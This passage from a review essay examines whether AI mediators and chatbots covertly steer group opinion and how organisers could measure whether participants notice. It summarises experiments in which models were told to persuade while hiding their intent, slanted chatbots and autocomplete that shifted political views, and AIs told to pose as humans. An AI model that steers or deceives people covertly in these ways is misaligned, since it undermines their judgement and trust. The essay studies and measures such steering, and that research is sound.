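The estimated slope was 0.11, with a *p*-value of 0.152. The results section reports no evidence of a relationship, which is more cautious than the summary's wording. The slope is positive, as one would expect if bias mattered, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.26. If both measures are plain proportions, as they appear to be, the upper end would be a large effect. The share of people who move towards agreeing would be 26 percentage points higher in a group whose statements all leaned towards agreeing than in one whose statements all leaned towards disagreeing.

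A more basic problem is that the test compares groups with one another, but the shift it is meant to explain was common to all of them. If the machine favoured easier asylum rules equally in every group, and this moved every group ten points in that direction, neither the bias scores nor the shifts would differ between groups. The test would then show no relationship between bias and movement, even though the machine had caused the entire shift.

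The bias score also depends on who is in the group. Suppose three members oppose a policy and score 0.2, while two support it and score 0.8. The median opinion is 0.2, but a perfectly proportional statement would score 0.44, so the test would count it as leaning towards "agree". Members of such a group tend to drift towards the majority view, "disagree". In a group with the opposite split, both the lean and the drift reverse. Fair mediation would therefore produce a negative slope between bias score and opinion change, which could cancel out a positive slope from real bias unless the analysis adjusts for how each group was divided at the start.

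Finally, the position scores are noisy. The scores of participants' own texts accounted for 41% of the variation in the ratings the participants gave, and random error in a measure usually makes its relationship to anything else look weaker than it is. The scores may also be a poor measure of which reasons a statement included or left out.

The test still helps rule out crude steering, in which the machine pushes some groups much harder than others and they move accordingly. The team also found that 96% of group statements fell within the range of opinions their members had expressed, so the machine rarely took a group to a position that nobody held. The test cannot exclude a modest lean in the same direction in every group, which audits of restatements have found in other language models.

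A better check would be to take the questions on which opinion moved and test whether the statements, averaged over all groups, sat further towards "agree" than a proportional mixture of the members' opinions would. This should be feasible because the questions and data are public, as Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper.

### Reflecting with an AI before the discussion

The assembly had no groups that discussed the nine questions without the AI, so nobody knows how opinions would have changed without it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that deals best with this problem. The researchers assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes chatting with an AI about their opinion, writing about it alone using the same questions, or watching an unrelated video. Participants then discussed a policy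 by text for ten minutes in 391 groups of three, with no AI present. The three policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting police use live facial recognition in public, and requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

To keep the AI neutral, its instructions prohibited it from arguing for either side, praising a view or trying to make anyone less extreme. But they allowed it to raise one competing consideration when that seemed helpful, and they included each person's initial rating of the policy. The AI therefore still chose what to bring to whose attention.

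The table gives results on a seven-point scale of agreement. The first two rows count movement in either direction.

| | AI chat | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average movement before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
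| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most extreme members during the discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

People don't give exactly the same answer twice, as the video group's 0.24 shows. More than half of the movement in the AI condition might have happened without any reflection. Writing alone added 0.06 to the video group's movement, and the AI added another 0.12. The video group then moved more during the discussion (0.70, compared with 0.55 for the AI group), so by the end all three conditions had moved by almost the same amount.

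Li and colleagues say that the earlier movement could be genuine reflection or "undesirable AI steering". They lean towards reflection because the total amount of movement was the same in every condition. This is a weak argument, since equal amounts of movement can be in different directions. In a group of four, the average movement is one point whether everyone moves up a point or two people move up a point and two move down, but the group's average opinion shifts only in the first case.

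More reassuringly, Li and colleagues also found that the direction of opinion change did not differ between the conditions. On average, participants became less favourable to facial recognition (by 0.34 points) and to the Medicaid requirement (by 0.33), while opinion on broadcasting did not change. If the AI had been steering people, opinions in its condition should have shifted differently from those in the other two.

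However, the study could easily have missed an AI that added a fifth of a point in one direction, because with three policies and three conditions, it had only about 43 groups for each combination. If the groups' average changes have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, then by the formula used earlier for planning trials, a study with 43 groups per condition can reliably detect only a difference of at least about half a point. That is more than the whole shift on either policy.

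These results show that a shift of a third of a point, in the same direction across many groups, can occur when no AI takes part in the discussion. The five shifts in the citizens' assembly could therefore have occurred without the AI's influence. The groups that had only watched a video still ended up closer together than they began, so discussion between people can produce the convergence that the Habermas Machine team did not find when people only rated each other's opinions.

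### A small shift with two different facilitators

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu and colleagues put a live AI facilitator into the discussions of 894 people in groups of three. In the first study, the facilitator followed instructions that the researchers had written for each type of task. In the second, which used new groups, it followed 53 rules that a language model had compiled from the first study's transcripts and participants' feedback. One of the three tasks was an open discussion of a motion on either police use of facial recognition or the Medicaid work requirement.

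In both studies, participants moved towards the motion by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues mention this in their ethics statement as a sign that opinions moved "only slightly". Every group had an AI facilitator, so the studies can't show how much opinions would have moved without one. The figure also combines two motions, and a larger movement on one could be offsetting an opposite movement on the other.

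The facilitator in the second study spoke 25% less often and used 29% fewer words than the one in the first, yet the shift was the same. This is weak evidence that the facilitator's words did not cause the shift, since fewer words should probably have moved people less. But both facilitators ran on the same Gemini model and could lean the same way regardless of how much they say. The two studies also had different participants and took place at different times.

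A second clue points the other way. Li and colleagues used the same facial recognition motion and nearly the same Medicaid one, on the same research platform, and their participants moved against both. Opinion shifted towards the motions by about 4% of the scale when an AI facilitated the discussion, and away from them by about 6% when none did. The facilitator may explain the difference, but Li and colleagues also gave everyone a factual briefing first and tried to put supporters and opponents in the same group, and either of these could change the direction of the shift. A few dozen groups without a facilitator, recruited at the same time as the facilitated ones, would have been far more informative than this comparison.

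Another task in these studies resembles the charity experiment described earlier. Each group had to agree on which of three charities would receive $3. Groups reached unanimous agreement 88.2% of the time with the first facilitator and 83.8% with the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report how often groups agreed, but not which charities they chose. The Global Fund for Women was among the options 99 times, so the data could show whether one facilitator's groups chose it less often than the other's.

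### More information but no better decision

The largest trial with an unfacilitated control group comes from Microsoft Research. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups, which had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. In this hidden-profile task, each member received different facts. Everyone's own facts favoured Myloria, but the full set of 30 favoured Eldoron. About 70 groups were assigned to each of four conditions: no help, a one-time message encouraging them to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator.

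Groups with the AI brought up 2.9 more facts than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, who was another recruit, not a professional. Yet only 23% of the groups with the AI chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the groups with no help. Besides leaving some facts unshared, groups seem to have given more weight to facts about Myloria than to facts about the other cities. If they had simply added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% of those with the AI and 60% of those with no help would have picked Eldoron.

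The researchers found no significant difference between the four conditions in how often groups chose Eldoron. This is some evidence that facilitation alone does not change decisions much, but the estimate is imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 23 percentage points lower in the AI groups than in the groups with no help to 6 points higher.

The experiment provides even less evidence about biased wording. The researchers invented the three cities and gave the facilitator no information about them. The task therefore removed the usual source of bias, which is what a model learned in training about topics such as gun control, asylum or women's charities.

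The AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, often to draw in someone quiet, whereas human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. Everyone contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI's groups and 39% of the groups with no help. This matters for political discussions because if the quiet members of a real group mostly hold the same view, encouraging them to speak changes the balance of arguments. Most people would call that fair, but it could still change the outcome, and comparing groups with and without a mediator doesn't separate this effect from any effect of slanted wording.

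### Suggested rephrasings and deliberately biased mediators

In the 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, the oldest of the AI studies, the AI's suggested rephrasings did not shift policy positions. This is probably in large part because users could reject any suggestion and the AI never spoke for both people or told them what they agreed on. A mediator that writes group statements has more opportunities to influence people than this assistant had.

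In all these experiments, the AI was meant to be neutral or merely helpful, so the results estimate accidental steering and give little evidence of how far an operator could move a group on purpose. Two studies described earlier come closer to testing this, but neither shows how much further a group would move with a covertly slanted AI mediator than with an ordinary one. Johnson and colleagues had no pairs who worked without their voice agent, and the slanted moderators in Spada and Vreeland's trial were people who argued openly.

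### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because they used different tasks. An AI can only slant a discussion towards an option if something in its training or instructions favours that option, so tasks about charities or asylum policy are better tests for slant than tasks about invented cities.

Opinions also shift more easily when they are not already settled. In the citizens' assembly, opinion on Brexit, already shaped by years of national argument, did not shift. In the charity study, by contrast, most participants were probably dividing money among organisations they knew little about. A restated number or a well-timed question can strongly influence someone without a settled view. Organisers should therefore expect more steering on an unfamiliar planning proposal than on a famous controversy. This is a concern for local consultations, which often deal with unfamiliar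 proposals.

The effect of discussion length is harder to assess because all the discussions were short, from five minutes per decision in the charity study to about fifteen with the Habermas Machine. The shortest produced the clearest sign of steering, so length can't be the main explanation. But none of these experiments had a group return to the same question over several meetings with the same mediator. The assembly met three times, but it discussed new questions each week. The gradual build-up that Tsirtsis and colleagues predict in their model of repeated restatement is therefore untested in live groups.

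The studies differ most importantly in what the researchers measured. Measuring total movement or the number of facts shared can miss a change in the decision, just as a consensus score can. Tessler and colleagues recorded the direction of movement in the assembly, and Liu and colleagues recorded it for the motions, but neither had a comparison group without the AI. Li and colleagues had both direction and a control group, and found "no difference". If they used their existing data to publish the average shift for each policy and condition, with a margin of error, that would put an upper limit on how much their AI could have steered people.

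## Measuring whether participants notice

Steering is covert if participants do not recognise it, so a trial has to measure whether they notice it as well as how much their opinions change. Organisers who ask about this at all tend to ask one question at the end, such as whether the AI seemed fair. The answers are hard to interpret because a participant can be unaware of several things.

### Four things a participant may not know

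A participant may not know that an AI is present, or may know this but not that it leans towards one option. She may not realise that her opinion has changed since the start, or may realise this but not that the mediator changed it.

People can notice that an AI has influenced them without noticing that it is slanted. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025), Americans discussed politics one to one with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral, without being told which. The paper reproduces one conversation in which a Republican began by agreeing with laws that allow more apartment buildings. The conservative chatbot kept bringing up what "opponents argue" about traffic, crowding and property values. The participant replied that it had made great points, and ended up strongly opposing the laws. This person knew that they were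 talking to an AI and that it had changed their mind, but gave no sign of knowing that it was slanted.

Each kind of knowledge needs its own question, and something to check the answers against.

| What the participant may know | Question to ask | What to compare the answers with |
|---|---|---|
| An AI is present | Which of these messages did an AI write? | The log of the discussion |
| It leans one way | If the mediator favoured an option, which was it? | Answers from groups whose mediator leaned the other way or not at all |
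| Their own view moved | What did you answer at the start? | The answer they gave at the start |
| The mediator moved it | What would you have answered without the mediator? | The average answer in the unmediated control group |

The first question is useful even if the organiser has announced the AI. Participants who know that an AI wrote the summaries may still misremember one of its phrases as another member's remark, and their answers can reveal this.

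### Asking without giving the answer away

Organisers should ask all four questions before debriefing participants on what the study was testing. Asking about bias suggests that there was some, so a sensible order is the final opinion first, then an open question about how the discussion went, then the questions about the participant's own views, and last the questions about the mediator. Participants should answer privately, and before they hear the group's result, because they could otherwise guess the mediator's preference from the winning option.

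Suppose a neighbour rates closing the street at 40 out of 100 before the discussion and 55 afterwards, and then recalls her first answer as 52. She moved 15 points but is aware of only three. People's memories of their old opinions tend to drift towards their current ones, so members of an unmediated group will make similar errors. The mediator's contribution is the difference in recall error between mediated and unmediated groups. Asking people whether they changed their minds is less informative. As described earlier, many participants in the Habermas Machine experiments said their view had not changed but preferred the machine's statement to their own text.

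Participants can't know for certain what they would have thought after a different discussion, so individual answers to the last question in the table mean little, but their average is still useful. Suppose support for closure ends at 50 in the unmediated groups and 58 in the mediated ones. If members of the mediated groups estimate, on average, that they would have ended at 57 without the mediator, they have recognised one point of the eight-point shift.

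The best way to test whether participants can tell which way the mediator leans is the mirrored trial described earlier, in which some mediators lean towards closure and others against it. If participants can't tell, the same share in each arm will say that the mediator favoured closure. Asking which way the mediator leaned is better than asking whether it was biased, because people who distrust every AI may report bias without having noticed any, but their distrust won't help them name the correct direction.

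### Correcting for guesses

Participants may call a mediator biased for reasons other than steering, such as guessing or annoyance at how the discussion went. If 30% of participants in steered groups call the mediator biased, but 20% in unsteered groups do too, many of the answers in the steered groups must have such a source, and 30% should not be treated as the share who noticed the steering.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the ability to tell a difference from the readiness to say that there is one. A person in a steered group who says "biased" scores a hit, and a person in an unsteered group who says it raises a false alarm. The measure of ability is called d-prime:

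*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 30% is 0.52 standard deviations below the middle and a rate of 20% is 0.84 below, so *d′* is −0.52 − (−0.84), or 0.32. If participants could not tell steered from unsteered mediators, *d′* would be zero. With a *d′* of 0.32, a randomly chosen person from a steered group would have a stronger impression of bias than a randomly chosen person from an unsteered group 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

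A cruder calculation gives the share of people who noticed. It assumes that everyone either notices the steering or guesses, and that guessers say "biased" 20% of the time in both kinds of group. On that assumption, 12.5% of the people in the steered groups noticed. Guesses from the remaining 87.5% supply another 17.5 percentage points, which is more than half of the 30% who said "biased".

At the usual significance level and power, a trial needs about 290 people per arm to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 20%. It needs more when people answer in groups, because members of a group share the same experience. The comparison also assumes that the "unsteered" mediator has no lean. If an audit finds one, some of the responses counted as false alarms are correct, and *d′* comes out too low.

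A low *d′* alone does not show covert steering. Participants may have noticed nothing because the mediator had no effect, so an organiser should report *d′* together with the measured shift in opinion.

### Hidden promotion in a book-buying chatbot

The clearest measurements of whether people notice steering come from shopping, where each person dealt with an AI alone, not as part of a mediated group. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A computer had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to one of five leading language models.

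Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they perceived no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | about 12% | 2.9% |
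| Chat, sponsored books listed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | about 10% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other results that Salvi and colleagues report.)

If we treat the neutral chat as the unsteered condition, *d′* is about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.25 for hidden persuasion. These values are rough because the neutral chat pushed sponsored books slightly by listing them first, and the hidden condition ran a few weeks later with new participants. But answers to the second question, about which books the system had favoured, support them. Among people who reported bias in the hidden condition, 68% of the books they named were sponsored, compared with 38% in the neutral chat, so some of them had evidently noticed real bias. Both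 ways of correcting for guesses suggest that only about 5% to 7% of participants in the hidden condition truly noticed it.

The influence was probably harder to notice because much of it came from what the model left out. When the model was openly persuading, it wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each alternative. The gap was 29 words when it was hiding its intent, and close to zero in the neutral chat. The choice of a sponsored book was most strongly associated with caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. A shopper sees only one conversation and can't know that another book deserved a better description, but an auditor with all the transcripts can count the words about each book. Counting the words a mediator writes about each option would be equally easy.

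Hiding the intent also made the model less persuasive. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61% to 41%. This suggests that, at least with these instructions, making an AI's steering harder to notice also makes it weaker.

### Whether noticing protects people

The political experiment described above also had individuals chat with an AI. In it, 299 Republicans and Democrats gave opinions on obscure policies and, in the role of mayor, divided a budget among four services. The biased chatbots swayed members of both parties. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot, for example, cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

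At the end of the study, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the AI models had been "biased in any way". Of those who used a biased chatbot, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". The analysis left out the answers of people who used the neutral chatbot, so the 54% is hard to interpret. If 40% of the neutral group also said yes, *d′* would be about 0.35, and if 20% did, it would be about 0.94. The question also did not ask which way the chatbot leaned, and no follow-up asked participants whether their own views had moved.

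Fisher and colleagues conclude that people who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not. They acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to show a difference, but their test also used a single coefficient for noticing across users of the liberal and conservative chatbots. If noticing protects people, it would make users of the liberal chatbot shift less towards liberal views and users of the conservative chatbot shift less towards conservative views, and these effects would largely cancel out in a single coefficient. The same problem affects the finding that people who know more about AI are less susceptible. Comparing noticers with non-noticers separately for each chatbot would be a better test, although people who dislike a chatbot's politics may be more likely both to notice its bias and to resist it.

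In the conversations, the biased and neutral chatbots used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different aspects of the budget, such as safety in one case and fairness in another. This may be why a slant is hard to spot, since someone looking for pushy language would have found about as much of it from the neutral chatbot as from a biased one.

### Biased writing suggestions

Mediators also word people's views for them, and the closest evidence on this comes from writing assistants that suggest how to finish a sentence. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

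Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, in which 2,582 people wrote alone about public issues. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware both that its suggestions were biased and that they had been influenced. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and fracking. The suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others, so the effect was not limited to one political direction.

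One group read a list of AI-generated arguments for standardised testing instead of receiving suggestions as they typed. Their attitudes shifted less, so part of the effect seems to come from writing the words oneself. A participant who only reads a mediator's summary is more like this group. One who edits and approves the mediator's version of her own opinion is more like the people who accepted suggestions, and may be more likely to come to believe that version.

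### A slant that nobody intended

In all these experiments, the researchers had told the AI to favour something. An unintended slant should be weaker and so harder to notice. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which 1,912 people read about two events in American history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968. Some read the Wikipedia entries, some read ordinary summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and others read summaries that the researchers had deliberately slanted. Readers of the ordinary summaries expressed slightly more liberal opinions about the events than readers of the Wikipedia entries.

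These people were reading alone, and the university's account does not mention any measure of whether they noticed. The comparison also cannot establish which text was neutral, because Wikipedia may have its own slant. But Daniel Karell, the senior author, says such influence can occur even when the information is accurate. If so, participants would not detect it by checking a mediator's summary for false statements.

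### Warnings

In the second of the two large writing experiments, the researchers told some people about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in attitudes. The researchers had expected a reduction, because such measures can protect people against misinformation.

Salvi and colleagues also tested a warning. They told some shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain products, and marked each of those products "Sponsored". Of these shoppers, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who faced the same persuasion without a warning. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a reduction of about 12 points. Even with a reduction that large, nearly half would still choose a sponsored book, far more than in the neutral chat.

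The detection score in this group rose only to 35.1%, although the labels were clearly visible. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to how the chatbot argued. Some may also have thought that disclosed promotion doesn't count as bias. An organiser can reduce this ambiguity by asking participants which option the mediator favoured instead of whether it was "biased".

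Warnings do work in some settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which individuals judged whether tissue samples showed signs of a disease, in most cases with help from a fallible AI. People warned about AI errors picked up less of the AI's bias. But those participants could check the AI's answer against the proportion of dark and light cells in the sample. A mediator that makes one option sound slightly more attractive makes no mistake that a warned participant could find this way.

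Warnings can also make participants more suspicious without making them better at telling which mediators lean. Suppose a warning raises the share of people who say "biased" from 30% to 50% in steered groups and from 20% to 40% in unsteered ones. *d′* falls from 0.32 to 0.25, but an organiser who looks only at the steered groups would conclude that the warning helped people notice the steering.

### AI teammates that people took for humans

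In the studies described so far, each participant was alone with an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied groups, but their AIs posed as ordinary members and did not mediate. The 905 participants joined teams of three for a ten-minute text discussion about surviving in the cold, a dilemma involving self-driving cars, or the plot of a film. In many teams, one or two members were AIs instructed to be either supportive or contrarian and never to reveal that they were AIs.

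Participants judged 30.8% of the AIs and 27.6% of the humans to be AI, so they could barely tell the two apart (*d′* of about 0.09). Without the figure for humans, a reader might think participants had caught almost a third of the AIs.

The AIs still affected the teams. In teams of two humans and one AI, a contrarian AI made members feel less safe to speak up and lowered the quality of the discussion, as rated by people who did not know which teams had AIs. A supportive AI improved the discussion. These effects remained when Yan and colleagues adjusted for how well each participant could detect the AIs. They call this gap between influence and detection the "social blindspot".

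This study is about the first kind of knowledge, whether an AI is present, which an organiser can supply by announcing the mediator. The AIs were assigned a manner but not an opinion, so the results are weak evidence of whether a group would notice a mediator favouring one opinion. They do show that ten minutes of group conversation is not enough to expose an AI that behaves like a person.

### What might be different in a group

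None of these experiments measured how many people notice a slanted mediator. There are reasons to expect that people in a group would notice slant more often than people using an AI alone, and reasons to expect they would notice it less often.

A group has more people who could notice steering than a single user does. If each of five members has an independent 12.5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one will notice is 49%. At the roughly 5% rate found for hidden promotion, that chance is 23%. Both figures are probably too high, because members who read the same summary tend to miss the same things. The person who notices also has to say so and be believed. When Johnson and colleagues' voice agent joined pairs in open conversation, sceptics encouraged one another, but in a caucus like the Habermas Machine's, a lone sceptic can't discuss their doubts with other members.

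Unlike the book buyers, participants in a discussion also know what they meant to say and can compare it with the restatement. This should help them notice gross distortions of their own views. It doesn't help them judge a restatement of someone else's view or a summary of what everybody said.

On the other hand, a restatement carries more authority in a group. To reject a sentence that begins "most of you feel", a participant has to doubt either the mediator or her own sense of what the others feel, and many people are reluctant to do either in front of others. Participants can also mistake a restatement for validation, as they did with the voice agent's replies in its private side rooms.

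I suspect that open discussion makes crude steering easier to notice, but that a slight lean remains about as hard to notice as it is in individual use. A mirrored trial could test this with little extra work by adding the four questions and comparing groups that talk among themselves with groups that communicate only through the mediator.

### Why satisfaction and trust ratings cannot detect steering

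Many organisers already collect ratings of satisfaction and trust, but high scores are weak evidence that no steering occurred. Ratings could detect steering only if they were reliably lower in steered groups than in unsteered ones, and there is little reason to expect this. People who do not notice steering have no reason to give a lower rating, and those who do may not mind if it favours their side. Some of Fisher and colleagues' participants argued with a chatbot that contradicted them, while others felt camaraderie with one that shared their views. Such reactions reflect whether participants agree with the AI at least as much as whether it is biased.

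Ratings also depend on other features of the system. Salvi and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with every version of the chatbot, even the ones that steered them heavily, than with the search engine. In Yan and colleagues' study of teams, the contrarian AIs made discussions worse, but the apparent fall in satisfaction was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

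Even a measure involving real money failed to detect the steering. Salvi and colleagues offered the book buyers a dollar in place of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in each condition, with no significant difference between conditions, so people the chatbot had steered seemed to value their choice as much as anyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three conditions where the model had tried to persuade people, and by about one point among those who had used the search engine.

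## Judging whether a measured shift is manipulation

If a trial shows that a mediator moved groups towards closing the street and that few participants noticed, the organiser still cannot conclude that anything improper happened. People deliberate partly to change their minds, and a clear briefing paper also changes readers' opinions without their keeping track of how. Influence is manipulation only if it bypasses or misleads people's judgement, and the size and direction of a shift cannot show whether it did.

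Organisers can use four tests to tell acceptable from unacceptable influence. They can compare the shift with one that a trusted process produces, ask whether people would accept the influence once they understood it, examine whether it worked by giving people reasons, and check whether the mediator treats opposing positions alike.

### Comparison with a trusted process

*DeliberationBench* is a detailed example of the first test. Its standard is the Deliberative Poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about a wealth tax can still agree that this is a fair way to form an opinion on it, so no one has to decide in advance which way opinion should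 move.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers then surveyed 4,088 other Americans before and after a chat with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. They assigned three-quarters of participants to discuss a policy topic and the rest to talk about travel. The policy chats lasted ten minutes on average. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

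About 44% of those who discussed policy said the chatbot had changed their views. The proposals that gained the most support in the original polls also tended to gain the most in the chats. This association was statistically significant for the proposals about chatbots (*p* = 0.01) and for the other political proposals (*p* = 0.02). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had much the same effect.

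This is some evidence against the fear that popular chatbots move opinion away from the views informed citizens would reach, but it is weaker than it looks because more than half of the proposals were about chatbots themselves. The travel group was also only a third as large as the policy group, so its average changes are about 1.7 times as noisy and any association in it is harder to detect. Directly testing whether the two groups' associations differ would be more convincing than noting that only one was significant.

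A correlation also does not detect a push that applies equally to every proposal. Suppose support for three proposals changed by −0.4, 0 and +0.4 points in the polls, and by +0.2, +0.6 and +1.0 points in the chats. The correlation is perfect, yet the chatbot has added 0.6 points of support to every proposal, and support for the first has risen instead of falling. Anyone using this test should therefore also report the average difference between the two sets of shifts.

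Even an exact match on every proposal would not show that the chatbot used fair means. Participants in a poll might come to support new nuclear plants after questioning engineers about waste, while a chatbot could produce the same shift with an invented safety statistic. The researchers warn that agreement in direction does not imply the same mechanism, and one of their results suggests that the mechanisms did differ. The standard deviation of opinions on the ten-point scale fell by about 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 in the chats, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not narrow in the chats. The researchers suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do.

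A sceptic can also question the standard, because somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials for a Deliberative Poll, and the researchers concede that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". If the briefing writers and the models rely on the same expert opinion, their influence may match because they share a slant. The reply is that the standard only has to be one that both sides would accept, and that the researchers treat a match as initial evidence and a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They also advise against training models to match the polls, because a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than the poll did.

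That reply is reasonable, but it means the comparison can only flag a shift for further investigation, not establish that it was manipulation. The comparison is also of little immediate use to a council, because nobody has held a Deliberative Poll about its street. The council would have to create its own standard by giving some groups balanced briefings and access to experts, and then compare the mediated groups' decisions with theirs.

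### Would people accept the influence if they understood it?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in *Nudge* (2008) that a government should not influence its citizens in ways it could not or would not defend publicly. An organiser can apply the same idea to a mediator by telling people what it did and asking whether they find it acceptable. For example, the organiser could tell them that the mediator mentioned one neighbour's proposal three times and every other proposal once.

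The question has to be whether people approve of how they were influenced, rather than whether they stand by the result. In Salvi and colleagues' study, few book buyers changed their minds about keeping their book when they learned which books were sponsored, but that does not mean they approved of how the chatbot had sold it to them.

A more serious difficulty is that the influence may have changed the people who now judge it. Someone the mediator has persuaded to support closure will probably judge its methods leniently. ERR's *LSE uuring*, an Estonian news report on an article in *Perspectives on Politics*, quotes co-author Elena Pro on a related concern, that citizens may become unable to tell their own reasoning from the system's influence.

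An organiser can avoid much of this problem by asking people who took no part in the discussion. The organiser tells half of them that the mediator's repetition favoured closing the street, and the other half that it favoured keeping it open. If 80% of each group object, they are objecting to the method, but if 80% of one group and 30% of the other object, many of them are judging the outcome.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, wants participants to be able to trace and contest how a system represents them while the discussion is still going on. Whether they actually accept the system's influence would then replace a judgment about whether they would. But a right to object doesn't help much if people don't notice anything to object to, and most people in the experiments on hidden influence didn't.

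### Did it work through reasons?

Influence passes this test if people changed their minds because of considerations they understood and found relevant. It clearly passes in the case of the neighbour who decided against closure after reading a true remark about ambulances, and clearly fails if a neighbour goes along with a majority that does not exist.

Most cases are harder to classify, because presenting reasons always involves some choice of wording, order and emphasis. People's own explanations are not reliable either. A neighbour who followed the apparent majority may sincerely say that she was thinking about traffic.

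A better approach is an experiment that keeps the reasons constant and varies only how the mediator presents them. Suppose some groups receive a summary that mentions a one-way system once, with the argument that it keeps a route open for ambulances. Other groups receive a summary that gives the same proposal and argument three times. If 30% of the groups that saw it once adopt the one-way system and 42% of the groups that saw it three times do, repetition accounts for the extra 12 points. This could be harmless if people missed the argument the first time. To check, the organiser can ask everyone afterwards what the argument was. If both sets of groups remember it equally well, the repetition probably worked in some other way, such as by making the proposal seem popular.

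A mediator can pass this test by persuading people only with reasons and still be unfair. For example, it might report three good reasons for closure and leave out three equally good reasons against it. To detect this, an organiser has to check how the mediator treats arguments against the side it favours.

### Does the mediator treat opposed positions alike?

Social choice theory has an exact version of this requirement, called neutrality. If every voter swaps two options on their ballot, a neutral voting rule must swap them in the result. An organiser can test a mediator this way by rewriting old transcripts so that supporters of closure become opponents and opponents become supporters, with arguments of similar strength. The mediator's summary of each rewritten transcript should mirror its summary of the original. No pair of transcripts will match perfectly. For example, a safer crossing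 has no exact counterpart among the reasons to keep a street open. The test therefore needs many pairs, and people to rate the arguments.

Neutrality requires a mediator to apply the same rule to both sides, even if that rule gives them different amounts of space. The usual complaint about equal treatment, that it creates false balance, applies to equal space. Giving both sides the same space misinforms the reader if four neighbours want closure and one does not, or if one side relies on a false claim about accident rates. A mediator that allots space in proportion to the number of supporters meets this requirement, and so does one that corrects every false claim, whichever side makes it.

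This also means that an organiser cannot use the test to choose a rule. Tessler and colleagues describe a predecessor of the Habermas Machine that combined predicted approval in several ways, from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. All of these rules are neutral, so choosing between them is a political decision, which the organiser should make openly and before the discussion. A mediator that misleads both sides equally would also pass the test, so the other tests are still needed.

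### Whether agreement is a fair goal

A mediator can be even-handed between positions and still push every group towards agreement. Some critics of the Habermas Machine think that aiming for agreement is itself a bias.

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the designers of the Habermas Machine misread Jürgen Habermas, who called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas thought that people must be open to agreement to have an honest discussion, but that they may well not reach it. But the machine always finishes by selecting a winning statement, so a group cannot conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. Participants also never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it.

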